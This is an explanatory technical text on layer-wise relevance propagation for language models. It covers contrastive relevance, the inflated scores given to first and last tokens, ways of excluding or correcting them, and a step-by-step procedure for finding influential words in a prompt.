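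Special tokens might account for the pattern. BERT's inputs contain CLS and SEP, and Llama's contain a start token. The researchers required at least two ordinary tokens per input for both GPT-2 and Llama, and the shortest input is two tokens for GPT-2 and three for Llama, so GPT-2's inputs apparently contain no special tokens. If the fixed-attention rule often ranks a special token above the subject, it would do worse on BERT and Llama but not on GPT-2. This is a guess, and GPT-2's first word also attracts a lot of attention, whatever it is. Repeating the comparison without special tokens would test this explanation.

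### Subtracting one output from another

The benchmark tests explanations of the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", rather than the logit of "are" alone. These are contrastive explanations, which attribute the difference between the scores of two possible outputs. Subtraction can remove relevance that both outputs share, which may include much of the relevance at the start and end of a prompt.

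It works because LRP is linear in the relevance it starts from. The epsilon rule multiplies the incoming relevance by a fraction that depends on the prompt but not on the output being explained. The same is true of the rules for products and normalization. AttnLRP's softmax rule is also linear in the relevances, because the forward pass fixes the attention scores and weights in it. The whole backward pass is therefore a single matrix $M$ for a given prompt. With $x_T^L$ for the final vector at the last position, $U_w$ and $U_f$ for the output columns of the two tokens, and $\odot$ for multiplication component by component,

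$$R^{(w-f)} = M\bigl[x_T^L \odot (U_w - U_f)\bigr] = R^{(w)} - R^{(f)} .$$

Ferrando and colleagues write the contrastive version of ALTI-Logit as the same kind of difference. LXT's example code on PyPI starts the backward pass from a user-selected logit. Starting from the difference between two logits instead gives the contrastive scores in one backward pass.

Suppose the explanations of "dogs" and "toys" for the same prompt are as follows (the numbers are invented):

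| | Start token | Keyword | Last token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance for "dogs" | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Relevance for "toys" | 3.0 | −0.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Difference | 0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

In a heatmap for "dogs" alone, scaled to the largest score, the keyword appears at a quarter of full intensity. In the contrastive heatmap it is the strongest token, and the start token disappears.

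A method is no longer linear if it discards negative values during propagation or at the end. The combined token and position score of Bakish and colleagues discards them, so its score for the difference between two logits isn't the difference between its scores for each logit.

### Earlier evidence that contrast helps

The idea came to LRP from image classification. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) found that LRP produced almost identical heatmaps for different classes, even for ten picked at random from a network's top hundred. The heatmaps highlighted whatever objects stood out in the picture. They wrote that subtracting a heatmap for the other classes "cancels the common parts".

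In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) extended contrastive explanations to language models, to show why a model predicts one word rather than another. They argue that predicting a word involves many decisions at once, such as its part of speech, tense and meaning, and that an ordinary explanation mixes the evidence for all of them. For example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the token right before the prediction, here "from", which determines the "-ing" ending. Contrasting "barking" with "crying" highlights "dog", and contrasting it with "walking" highlights "stop".

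Yin and Neubig tested contrastive scores on sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical feature, using GPT-2 XL and the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. Contrastive scores agreed better than ordinary scores with the words that determine the grammar, and ordinary scores sometimes did no better than random ones. For most methods, the improvement was greater when the decisive word was further from the prediction, as one would expect if contrast removes a bias towards the last token. However, they tested gradients and the erasure of words, not LRP.

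Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, did use LRP, with the attention weights held constant, and found much smaller effects. For classifying sentiment as positive or negative, ordinary and contrastive relevance correlated at more than 0.99. With two classes, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so subtraction adds little. Contrast therefore can't be expected to remove high scores at CLS or SEP from a BERT model that sorts film reviews into two classes.

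They found larger differences when models had to choose among five medical occupations based on short biographies. The rank correlations were 0.88 to 0.93 for RoBERTa, 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2 and 0.38 to 0.62 for T5, which generates its answer as text. Contrast may therefore matter most for generated text, where every other word in the vocabulary is a possible alternative.

Arras and colleagues report contrastive explanations but no ordinary ones, so it is unclear how much of AttnLRP's success on Llama comes from its rules and how much from the subtraction.

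### End scores that survive the subtraction

A token at either end of the input keeps its relevance if it supports one output more than the other. In "My cats love to play with my", the final "my" supports a noun, so its relevance largely cancels when "dogs" is contrasted with "toys", another noun, but not when "dogs" is contrasted with "is". The start token can also favour one noun over another. If it scored 3.0 for "dogs" and 1.0 for "toys", the difference of 2.0 would exceed the keyword's 1.5.

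Very large scores can leave a sizeable difference even if they are nearly equal. A start token with a relevance of 40 for one output and 38 for the other still has a score of 2 after subtraction, which again exceeds the keyword's 1.5.

Subtraction also cancels a token's relevance only if the token gets the same amount for both outputs. A token that gets the same proportion of each can keep some relevance. Suppose the two outputs have logits of 8 and 6, and for both, the start token gets 50% of the relevance, the keyword 10% and the last token 40%. The contrastive scores are then 1.0, 0.2 and 0.8, which are in the same proportions, so the scaled heatmap does not change. If relevance collects at the ends because of the routes through the network, as the causal mask suggests, the proportions could well be similar for many outputs.

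Gu and colleagues' version avoids this problem by starting both backward passes with the same total relevance, so heatmaps with the same proportions cancel completely. However, the result no longer adds up to the difference between the logits.

Subtraction can also remove words that mattered. If "play" supports both "dogs" and "toys", it disappears from the contrastive heatmap, even though the model might not have predicted either word without it. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) describes a more serious failure of Gu and colleagues' method. In a small example network, the penalties from two other classes reduced an internal unit's relevance to zero, and the relevance ended up at the wrong input.

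### Explaining failures on standard benchmarks

Most of these tests used short sentences. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied contrastive AttnLRP to mistakes that Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters made on four standard benchmarks. IFEval tests instruction following, MATH tests mathematics, EvalPlus tests programming, and GAIA2 tests agents on long tasks, with inputs averaging 12,374 tokens.

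For each failure, four language models proposed the first token at which the answer went wrong, and human annotators checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. The researchers then looked for a contrast token to replace it. They kept a case only if the replacement led to a correct answer and the logits of the two tokens differed by more than 1. This left between 17% and 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, so the results cover only mistakes that changing a single token could have prevented.

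It's unclear how many cases that is. The percentages imply about 145 for IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus combined, but an appendix gives the total as 57.

In one case, the prompt asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas. Qwen3 0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma, where "and" would have been acceptable. In the contrastive heatmap, words with positive relevance favour the comma and words with negative relevance favour "and". The word "commas" in the instruction should have been strongly negative. It was for the 4-billion-parameter model but not for the 0.6B model, so the heatmap shows which instruction the smaller model had neglected.

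Such neglect of relevant words was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. The annotators judged that the heatmap alone explained most of the failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. Some others made sense only after the researchers traced relevance from layer to layer. On MATH, a large share remained unexplained even after this tracing. For example, the smallest model continued "$(1.0175)^{20} \approx 1.4$" with a 0 instead of a 1, and no word in the prompt accounts for that kind of arithmetic error.

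Whether a heatmap explains a failure is partly a matter of opinion. Two annotators initially agreed on 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the MATH cases and 47% of the EvalPlus cases. After they discussed their criteria, their agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88%.

Tan and colleagues also ran a masking test, which needed no such judgement. In 60 failures, they masked the highest-scoring tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took 1.7 tokens on average with AttnLRP, 2.0 with the fixed-attention rule and 3.7 with gradients. The small gap between the two LRP methods suggests that the choice of attention rule matters less here than in the subject–verb test. The researchers do not state whether they allowed the start token to be masked. If they did, some predictions may have changed simply because masking it disrupted the model.

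The choice of contrast token made a moderate difference. When the researchers tried three other contrast tokens in each of 12 cases, on average 7.5 of the ten tokens with the highest positive relevance stayed the same.

### First and last tokens in the contrastive heatmaps

Tan and colleagues found that the start token and other special tokens often received disproportionately high relevance even in contrastive explanations, which they attribute to attention sinks. They showed these tokens in grey and scaled the colours of the remaining tokens by the largest score among them. Qwen3 has no dedicated start token, so its chat prompts begin with a marker that opens the user's turn.

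Similarly, *ADAG* (2026) excluded the start token when tracing individual feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct back to the prompt, because most of the attribution for neurons in later layers went to that token.

The relevance that remains at the first position might be informative. In one MATH failure, Tan and colleagues found that the first token drove the preference for the wrong answer, while the reasoning in the prompt contributed very little. They conclude that the model had an internal bias towards that answer. This is plausible, but the causal mask could also have made relevance accumulate at the first position, and a single case can't distinguish between the two explanations.

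The last token did much better. Across the 57 cases, its average relevance in Qwen3 0.6B fell from 18.85 at the final layer to 0.66 at the input. That left 3.5% after 28 layers, a net loss of about 11% per layer. This is more direct evidence about retention than the vector lengths measured in BERT, although positive and negative relevance may have partly cancelled. The prompts averaged 54 to 169 tokens, depending on the benchmark, so the last token still held more than the 0.6% to 1.9% that an equal division would have given each token.

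The researchers also measured how much relevance passed directly between the first token and the last position in 23 cases that the heatmaps had not explained. It was about 0.15 times the relevance from all other sources in the early layers and 0.27 to 0.36 times in the late ones.

Tan and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on the first token. In their example from MATH, the first token's contribution, ignoring signs, fell from 0.145 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.041 in the 8-billion-parameter one. But the contribution of the other context tokens fell by almost the same proportion, from 0.246 to 0.074. The first token's contribution was 59% as large as theirs in the smallest model and 55% in the largest, so this case gives little reason to expect the first token to stand out less in larger models' heatmaps.

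## Finding influential words when the first and last tokens dominate

Suppose LRP gives the four tokens of a prompt relevances of 6.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 3.0, and the middle two are the content words. A program that divides every score by the largest and keeps those above 0.2 returns only the first and last tokens. If the program drops those two tokens before dividing, the score of the more relevant content word rises from 0.15 to 1.0.

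| | First token | Best keyword | Other content word | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 6.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Divided by the largest | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Divided by the total | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Ends dropped, divided by the largest | – | 1.00 | 0.67 | – |
| Ends dropped, divided by the total | – | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |

### What the end scores distort

The best keyword outranks the other content word in every row, so the bias affects a ranking less than a cut-off. The first and last tokens take the top two places, but a user who wants five words can ask for the top seven. Heatmaps, whose colours usually follow the second row, are harder to fix.

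Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, used a cut-off close to the one in the example. They studied methods for making a model forget particular knowledge, and wanted to know which words of a question the model relied on before and after forgetting. They calculated leave-one-out scores for the question's tokens from the average log probability of the answer's tokens. If fewer than 24% of the question's tokens had a positive score, they counted all the positive ones as "KeyTokens". Otherwise, they counted only tokens with a normalized score above 0.22.

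Both thresholds were tuned for leave-one-out scores and would not suit LRP. In the example, both content words fall below the 0.22 threshold, whether the scores are divided by the largest score or by their total.

The order in which the program drops the first and last tokens and rescales also matters. If it divides by the total and then hides the ends, the keyword stays at 0.09, a number that depends on a token the reader can no longer see. If the first token's relevance doubled to 12, the keyword's share would fall to 0.05 with no change in its own relevance. Negative scores make this worse. With a first token at −6.0, the four relevances sum to −1.5, so dividing by the total would make both content words' scores negative.

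Averaging relevance scores over many prompts can make an effect of position look like a property of a word. Suppose "please" is the first word in half of the prompts that contain it, and scores 6.0 in those prompts and 0.1 in the rest. Its average is 3.05, more than three times that of a keyword that scores 0.9 every time.

Tokenizers often split words, so the pieces also have to be rejoined to make a list of keywords. For a question about the pay of nurses in Scotland, Zhang and colleagues' KeyTokens included "n", the first piece of "nurses". Adding the pieces' relevance scores is the natural choice for LRP, because each score is a share of a total. For example, a name split into four pieces that score 0.3 each gets a score of 1.2.

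But the sum also includes the first or last token's score in the score of the whole word. If a prompt's first word is split into two tokens and the first scores 6.0, the word scores at least 6.0 unless the second token's score is negative. Dropping only the first token leaves the second in the list as half a word. A program that splits the text at spaces also attaches the final full stop to the last word, which adds the full stop's relevance to that word's score.

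### Which tokens researchers exclude

*MIRROR* presents a system that turns word problems into optimization models. Its two AttnLRP heatmaps are for the same problem, which is to find the cheapest mix of four foods that meets certain nutritional needs. Qwen2.5 7B got the problem wrong when the prompt had no worked examples and right when it had two, one about feeding sheep and one about kebabs and rice.

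The developers left the first token, which they call a "relevance sink", out of both heatmaps. The heatmap text begins "are a modeling assistant", so the missing token was apparently "You". Qwen's chat template, the fixed text that marks who is speaking, puts a marker before everything else. If the developers used the template and had already filtered out its tokens, the true first token was already gone and they had no good reason to drop "You". If they didn't use the template, "You" was the first token and could well have had a very high score.

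When the prompt had no examples, the heatmap highlighted generic terms such as "variables" and "JSON". With examples, it highlighted "linear programming", "calories" and "protein". The developers conclude that the examples directed the model to the right kind of structure. This is plausible, but they chose the problem because the examples had corrected the answer, so this case can't show what examples usually do.

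For their analysis, they followed Huang and colleagues, who exclude tokens by role instead of by position. Huang and colleagues had six Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models write optimization algorithms, and calculated the relevance of the prompt to each token $j$ of the code. They discarded special tokens, template tokens and the model's own earlier output. For each remaining prompt token $i$, they then calculated

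$$R_i = \frac{1}{|T_{\text{code}}|}\sum_{j \in T_{\text{code}}} \frac{|R_{i,j}|}{\sum_k |R_{k,j}|},$$

where $T_{\text{code}}$ is the set of code tokens and $k$ runs over the remaining prompt tokens. Every code token thus has equal weight, however large its logit. The absolute values avoid the problem with negative totals, but they hide whether a word supported the code or counted against it. A word with a relevance of +3 for one code token and −3 for the next comes out as highly relevant.

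This filter deals with both the first and last tokens. In these chat prompts, the first token is a start token or a template marker. The last token is part of the template when the model begins its answer, and part of the model's own output after that.

An ordinary word near the front could still have an inflated score. Huang and colleagues report that the example code and the "strategy", an instruction to refine the code or create something new, had the most influence in all six models. One of the two ranks first in each model, but in three models the task description, which opens the prompt in their sample heatmap, outranks the strategy. In Qwen 3 8B, the task description averages 1.17 thousandths of the total relevance per token, and the strategy averages 1.09. A single word could account for this gap. If the task description had 150 tokens, one word with 2% of the total relevance would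 add 0.13 thousandths to its average.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) uses two attribution methods other than LRP to compare the words that drive a model's answer with the words that drive its later explanation of that answer. It skips punctuation and formatting markers. This filter would remove a final full stop but not the final "my" in the prompt about the pets.

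They also found that rank correlation distinguished between explanations far better than cosine similarity, which depends on the size of the scores. On one set of commonsense questions, the worst and best of five explanations from Llama 3.1 8B had average rank correlations of 0.05 and 0.32 with the answer. Their average cosine similarities were 0.08 and 0.09.

High scores on the first and last tokens would make cosine similarity even less useful for comparing heatmaps. For example, two heatmaps with scores of 6.0, 0.9, 0, 3.0 and 6.0, 0, 0.9, 3.0 highlight different keywords, but their cosine similarity is 0.98 with the first and last tokens included and zero without them.

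The scores of the first and last tokens can also distort comparisons between whole parts of the input. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* applies AttnLRP to models that answer questions about images or sound. It divides the total relevance of the image or sound tokens by the total for all tokens. The image's share was 0.10 in LLaVA-1.5 7B, and the sound's share was 0.34 in Qwen2-Audio 7B. The paper concludes that text dominates.

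Its definition classes every input token as either text or image, so a start token would count as text. Suppose the start token had 50% of the relevance, the last token 20%, the other text 20% and the image 10%. The image's share would be 10% with the first and last tokens included and 33% without them.

The paper's main experiment is stronger evidence that the relevance scores are meaningful. While the model writes its answer, the method adjusts the keys and values to shift relevance towards the image. On questions about objects that were in the picture, this raised LLaVA's accuracy from 83.2% to 90.4%. Shifting relevance towards random tokens gave 83.4%, and shifting it away from the image gave 82.7%. The right answer to these questions was always "yes", so a greater tendency to say "yes" would also have raised accuracy. But on a full benchmark that also asks about absent objects, average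 accuracy rose from 79.8% to 87.9%.

Even so, the start token could be involved, because the method pushes hardest against the text tokens with the highest relevance. A dominant start token would receive most of that push.

Measuring relevance by position would show how often such exclusions are necessary. *ADAG* made a similar measurement in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, after removing the start token. It traced the activations of 128 randomly chosen feed-forward neurons in each layer back to the input. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. In later layers, more of the attribution came from tokens further back.

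They also looked for the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the next token in 100 web texts. In the lowest layer, this neuron was before the last position more than half the time, which fits the idea that relevance gradually moves away from the last position as it passes down through the layers. But both results concern neurons under a fixed-attention rule, so they don't show how much relevance the first or last input token receives.

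### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on a dominant start token | Effect on a keyword at either end | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop special tokens by role | Removes it | Keeps it, perhaps with an inflated score | None |
| Drop the first and last positions | Removes it | Loses it | None |
| Subtract the average for the position | Reduces it | Reduces it if the word often occurs there | LRP on a set of reference prompts |
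| Change the propagation rule | Varies between models | Keeps it | One more backward pass |
| Delete the top-scoring words | Confirms it as important | Keeps it, but can't separate word from position | One run per word |

Dropping special tokens by role is the safest of these remedies. The start token and the template tokens before the user's text are constants, so removing them loses no keywords. Template tokens after the text can attend to it, so their internal states vary, but they are not words that the user chose. However, this remedy does nothing about ordinary words at the start or end of the text.

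Dropping the first and last tokens by position also removes some real keywords. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, calculated leave-one-out scores from the probability of the model's original continuations. For "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", the full stop scored 14.80, "Tom" 7.65 and "played" 2.13. For "Construct a web address for a book recommendation website.", the full stop scored 4.00, "Construct" 2.04 and "book" 1.74. A program that drops the first and last tokens would report "played" as the most influential word of the first prompt, although "Tom" scored more than three times as high.

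Melamed and colleagues give four such examples, from two small models. The final punctuation ranks first in all four, and the opening word ranks second in three. These scores don't use propagation rules, so LRP is not the only method that ranks the first and last tokens highly. Four examples are too few to show how often this happens, but they are enough to rule out treating every first word as noise.

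A chat template also changes which token is last. If a user types "My cats love to play with my", the template then closes the user's turn and opens the assistant's, so the last token the model receives is usually the line break after the assistant's label rather than the final "my". Dropping the last token removes the line break but leaves the label. If a program filters out the template first, dropping the last token removes "my". Once the model has written the first word of its answer, that word becomes the last token.

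A template may insert a system message before the user's text, so the user's first word may be dozens of tokens from the start. In that case, there is no good reason to drop that word.

Subtracting the average score at each position would keep the words at the ends and remove only the part of their scores that is typical of their positions. This works if the effect of position is stable from prompt to prompt, but it can fail if the effect varies. Suppose the first token averages 6.0 over a set of reference prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.5. In a prompt where it scores 7.5, subtraction leaves 1.5, which still exceeds the keyword's 0.9.

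Dividing each token's difference from the average by the standard deviation at its position helps. The first token is then one standard deviation above its average. If the average and standard deviation at the keyword's position are both 0.2, the keyword is 3.5 standard deviations above. But the reference prompts need the same template, similar lengths and varied openings, and the program has to count the last positions from the end. If most of the prompts begin with "Translate", the average includes that word's real influence, and subtracting the average removes it.

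Changing the propagation rule helps only if the old rule caused the high score. In Arras and colleagues' grammar test, AttnLRP did better than the fixed-attention rule on Llama models but worse on GPT-2. *MIRROR* excluded the first token under AttnLRP, and *ADAG* excluded it under a fixed-attention rule, so neither rule reliably avoids the problem. Running both rules takes little compute, and a word that ranks high under only one of them is somewhat suspect. Agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the causal mask affects both in the same way.

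Checking the top words by deletion brings in evidence from outside LRP. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a measure called the top-$k$ drop,

$$\log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X_{\setminus k}),$$

where $Y$ is the model's answer, $X$ the input and $X_{\setminus k}$ the input without its $k$ highest-scoring parts. If the answer's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the drop is 1.39. This means little without a comparison, such as the drop from deleting $k$ random words.

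The start token has to be taken off the list before this test, because deleting it from the prompt could make even a useless list pass. Deleting an ordinary last word causes a milder version of the same problem, because it changes what kind of word has to come next. Deletion is therefore most informative about words in the middle of the prompt.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also let the user choose in advance which parts of the input to score, for example only the sentences of a document the model is asked about. If the question and the template surround the document, this excludes the first and last tokens from the ranking without assuming anything about their scores. However, scoring only the document can't find keywords in the question.

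### A recommended procedure

The steps below are a recommendation based on this comparison, not a published method, and the number of words to check is arbitrary. For a 500-word prompt, step 6 takes 12 extra runs of the model, while deleting each word in turn would take 500.

1. Print the exact tokens that the model receives. Label each one as start token, template, system message, user's text or the model's own output.
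2. Choose an output token that carries meaning, such as "dogs". If there is a plausible alternative, explain the difference between the two logits, which may cancel relevance that both outputs share.
3. Run LRP and save the signed scores. Record what fraction of the total absolute relevance falls on the first and last tokens, and publish it with the heatmap.
4. Exclude the start token and the template by role, and show them in grey. Keep ordinary words at both ends, but mark their scores as uncertain.
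5. Add up the pieces of each word and keep punctuation separate. Rescale the scores only after this.
6. Make a shortlist of the five words with the largest absolute scores, plus the first and last words of the user's text. Replace each in turn with a neutral word, changing all its occurrences together, and record how the logit or logit difference from step 2 changes. Do the same for five low-scoring words. A shortlisted word counts as a keyword only if its effect is clearly larger than theirs.
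7. If an ordinary word is the very first token, put a line break in front of it and run LRP again. If the answer stays the same and the word's score drops to the level of its neighbours, most of the original score came from its position.
8. Delete the sentences that contain no shortlisted word, one at a time. If the answer changes, LRP may have missed a keyword in that sentence, so test its words individually.
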